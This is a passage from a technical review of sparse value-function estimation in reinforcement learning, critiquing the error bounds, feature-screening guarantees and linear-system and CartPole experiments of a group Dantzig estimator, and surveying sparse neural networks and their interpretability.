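The condition can never hold as printed. A full set of splines is redundant, so some changes to the coefficients leave every value unchanged and make the left side zero. Dropping one spline per curve fixes this, and the theory presumably still holds after that change.

### What the error bound says about irrelevant features

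With $d$ features, of which $d_0$ are relevant, and $m$ splines per curve, the largest error in the estimated value over all states is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\frac{d_0\, m \log(\max(N,d))}{\sqrt N}.$$

The logarithm applies to the number of records or features, whichever is larger. With 2,000 records, it is 7.6 for anything from ten to 2,000 features and only 13.8 for a million. Relevant features raise the bound much more, since doubling their number doubles it. For the least smooth curves the theory allows, halving the bound again takes about ten times as many records.

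The constant is unknown. If it were 1, the bound for four relevant features, eight splines and 2,000 records would be 5.4, far above most of the errors in the linear experiment described below. The formula is useful for comparing problem sizes but not for guaranteeing the accuracy of a particular estimate.

Zhao and colleagues also allow the remaining curves to be small instead of exactly zero. To keep the same rate, the combined length of these curves' coefficient vectors must shrink roughly like $N^{-0.4}$, which is about 0.05 at 2,000 records. A hundred vectors of length 0.001 add up to 0.1, about twice that, so many weak features can be a problem here, as they were for LARS-TD.

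### Screening keeps relevant features but may keep others

After fitting, the screening rule keeps a feature if the norm of its coefficient vector exceeds a threshold for at least one action. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rule keeps every relevant feature. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule removes irrelevant features, so a rule that kept all 100 features would also satisfy it.

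The guarantee also requires the mean square of every relevant feature's curve to be at least some value $v$, which determines the threshold. $v$ isn't known in advance, and an analyst who sets it too high can drop a weak but relevant feature.

Their bound on the coefficients implies that irrelevant curves eventually fall below the threshold, because an irrelevant curve's coefficients consist entirely of error. But the log may have to be very long. With $v = 0.64$ and eight splines, the threshold is about 0.1. If the unknown constants were all 1 and four features were relevant, the bound would take more than half a million records to fall to 0.1.

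Knockoff methods are designed to limit false selections. They give each variable a synthetic copy that has no effect of its own and select the variable only if it clearly does better than its copy. *Where to Intervene* (2025) uses them in deep reinforcement learning, but to select dimensions of the action rather than features of the state.

### Tests with a linear system and CartPole

Zhao and colleagues compare the group Dantzig estimator with two others. SAVE solves similar equations, but Shi and colleagues designed it for a small, fixed number of features. Lasso fitted Q-evaluation (Lasso-FQE) comes from *Sparse Feature Selection Makes Batch Reinforcement Learning More Sample Efficient* (2020). In each round, it uses a separate part of the data to regress the reward plus the discounted previous estimate on the features, with a Lasso penalty.

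The first experiment uses a linear system with ten or 100 features and a discount factor of 0.8. The reward and the policy use only the first four features, which influence one another in pairs, so the second condition above holds. Each setting has 100 runs. The table gives root mean squared errors for the estimated value at the state where all features are zero.

| Features | Trajectories × steps | SAVE | Lasso-FQE | Group Dantzig |
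|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 × 20 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 50 × 40 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 20 × 20 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 30 × 40 | 5.65 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50 × 30 | 18.53 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 50 × 40 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

With 50 trajectories of 40 steps, going from ten to 100 features raised the group Dantzig estimator's error from 0.07 to 0.12, a moderate increase for 90 irrelevant features. SAVE did about as well with 400 records but failed badly with 1,500. With 100 features, there are 1,402 coefficients to estimate after removing one redundant spline per curve. This may explain the failure, because unpenalised least-squares methods are often least stable when the number of records is close to the number of coefficients.

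The printed description of the system can't be complete. It gives 0.80 to 0.90 as the range from which the entries of each 2 × 2 block of the transition matrix are drawn. If this applies to all four entries, the features can grow by at least 60% per step, which is too fast for the discount factor to offset, and the values would be enormous. The code presumably uses a different matrix.

In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues added 76 noise features to the four real ones in CartPole. The evaluated policy pushes left or right at random, while the logged policy tends to push in the direction the pole leans. The discount factor is 0.98, and the true value at the zero state is about 33.5.

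| Trajectories × steps | SAVE | Lasso-FQE | Group Dantzig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 12.53 | 12.86 | 8.78 |
| 80 × 50 | 357.95 | 12.88 | 4.79 |
| 50 × 70 | 5.32 | 3.26 | 1.85 |
| 80 × 70 | 9.93 | 3.46 | 1.36 |

The group Dantzig estimator had the smallest error in all twelve settings. Its error was about 4% of the true value with the most data and 26% with the least. On average it overestimated the value in every setting, which is more dangerous than underestimating it for someone deciding whether to adopt a policy.

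Lasso-FQE's error depended on trajectory length but hardly on the number of trajectories, so sampling noise can't be the main cause. Each round of fitted Q-evaluation adds one more step of reward to the estimate. If the number of rounds depended on trajectory length, Lasso-FQE may have stopped too early on short trajectories.

Both experiments set the tolerance $\lambda$ to 0.001. In the theory, $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt m \log(\max(N,d))/\sqrt N$, which is between about 0.5 and 0.85 for the linear system with 100 features. The constant of proportionality is unknown, but it must be large for the proof to hold. The experiments therefore used much weaker regularisation than the theorems assume.

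Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy only at the zero state. This is a natural starting point for CartPole, but accuracy there doesn't show whether each curve is right, because one that is too high at zero can offset another that is too low. In the linear system, this measurement also misses much of an additive model's error, because the reward contains $0.7(x_1x_3 + x_2x_4)$ and both products are zero at that state. At $x_1 = x_3 = 1$, the first product adds 0.7 to the immediate reward, and no sum of curves can reproduce that product over all states. An average error over many states would have included states where these products are not zero.

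The experiments have no neural baseline, so they don't show whether a network would have estimated the values better. The results also don't include how many relevant and irrelevant features the screening rule kept, although these would have been easy to count in the simulations.

### Dropping inputs from a neural network

The group penalty has a direct counterpart for neural networks. If a penalty groups all of a feature's first-layer weights and sets them to zero, the network can no longer use that feature. Other methods rearrange the network's connections instead.

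In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Grooten, Sokar and colleagues trained networks to control simulated walking robots after adding noise features, which made up as much as 99% of the inputs. Each network's first layer has only 20% of the possible connections. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm drops the weakest 5% of these connections and adds the same number at random places. Connections to useful features tend to grow stronger and survive.

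On a humanoid robot where 90% of the features were noise, two standard algorithms failed to learn a decent policy. With the sparse layer, both performed about as well as the standard versions did without noise. On three simpler robots, the sparse layer still worked when 98% of the features were noise. The CartPole test was similar, with 95% noise features, but Zhao and colleagues had at most 5,600 records, whereas the robot networks could train for a million steps.

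The method reduces the influence of noise features without removing them all. One robot has 17 real features, and when 90% of the inputs are noise, it has 170 inputs in total. With 256 units in the first hidden layer, the policy network keeps about 8,700 input connections. The real features can use at most 17 × 256 = 4,352 of these, so at least about half must come from noise features. Anyone who wanted a list of relevant features would still have to choose a threshold, and no theorem guarantees that the relevant features would pass it.

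### Is a pruned network easier to inspect?

Pruning removes individual weights, usually to save computation or improve training. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed weights at random before training. Networks with about 109 million parameters improved as sparsity rose, with returns up to 40% higher than the full networks, but networks with 4.5 million parameters got much worse at high sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the large network still has about 11 million weights. Random removal also doesn't target irrelevant features.

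A network can also use few units without pruning. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with PPO on top of a fixed, random image-processing network. In Pong, only one to three units in the next layer were active. Those units receive 3,136 image features, so a reader can't tell which features the agent uses just from knowing that few units are active.

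The pattern of surviving connections is also weak evidence about the task. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the best of five sparse structures depended on whether the hidden weights were fixed or learned. Connecting units to neighbouring parts of the input was not best even in tasks where spatial layout should matter.

Most evidence on whether sparsity makes computations simpler comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can perform a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.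 One circuit, which closes a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and nine connections. But these models are very inefficient to train and run, and a researcher needed about a day to interpret each circuit.

Removing weights from an already trained model worked less well. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70% or 90% of the weights in an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct clusters, but the circuits for recognising each class overlapped as much as before and grew slightly, from 15.0% to about 15.7% of the nodes. The two studies differ in the type of model and the method, so we can't tell from them whether training with sparse weights from the start explains the better result.

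The results for reinforcement learning are limited. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), pruned agents performed about as well as unpruned ones, and in some cases the researchers could read the agent's location from its internal state more accurately. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) prunes small policy networks into separate modules, which a person can try to match to functions. Neither method produces a curve for each feature.

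For someone who wants to read a value function, the number of inputs matters more than the number of weights. If input selection left only charge and distance, one heatmap per action would show the whole value function, even if the network had a million weights. With ten inputs, no set of curves and heatmaps is guaranteed to show all of it, even after 90% of the weights are removed.
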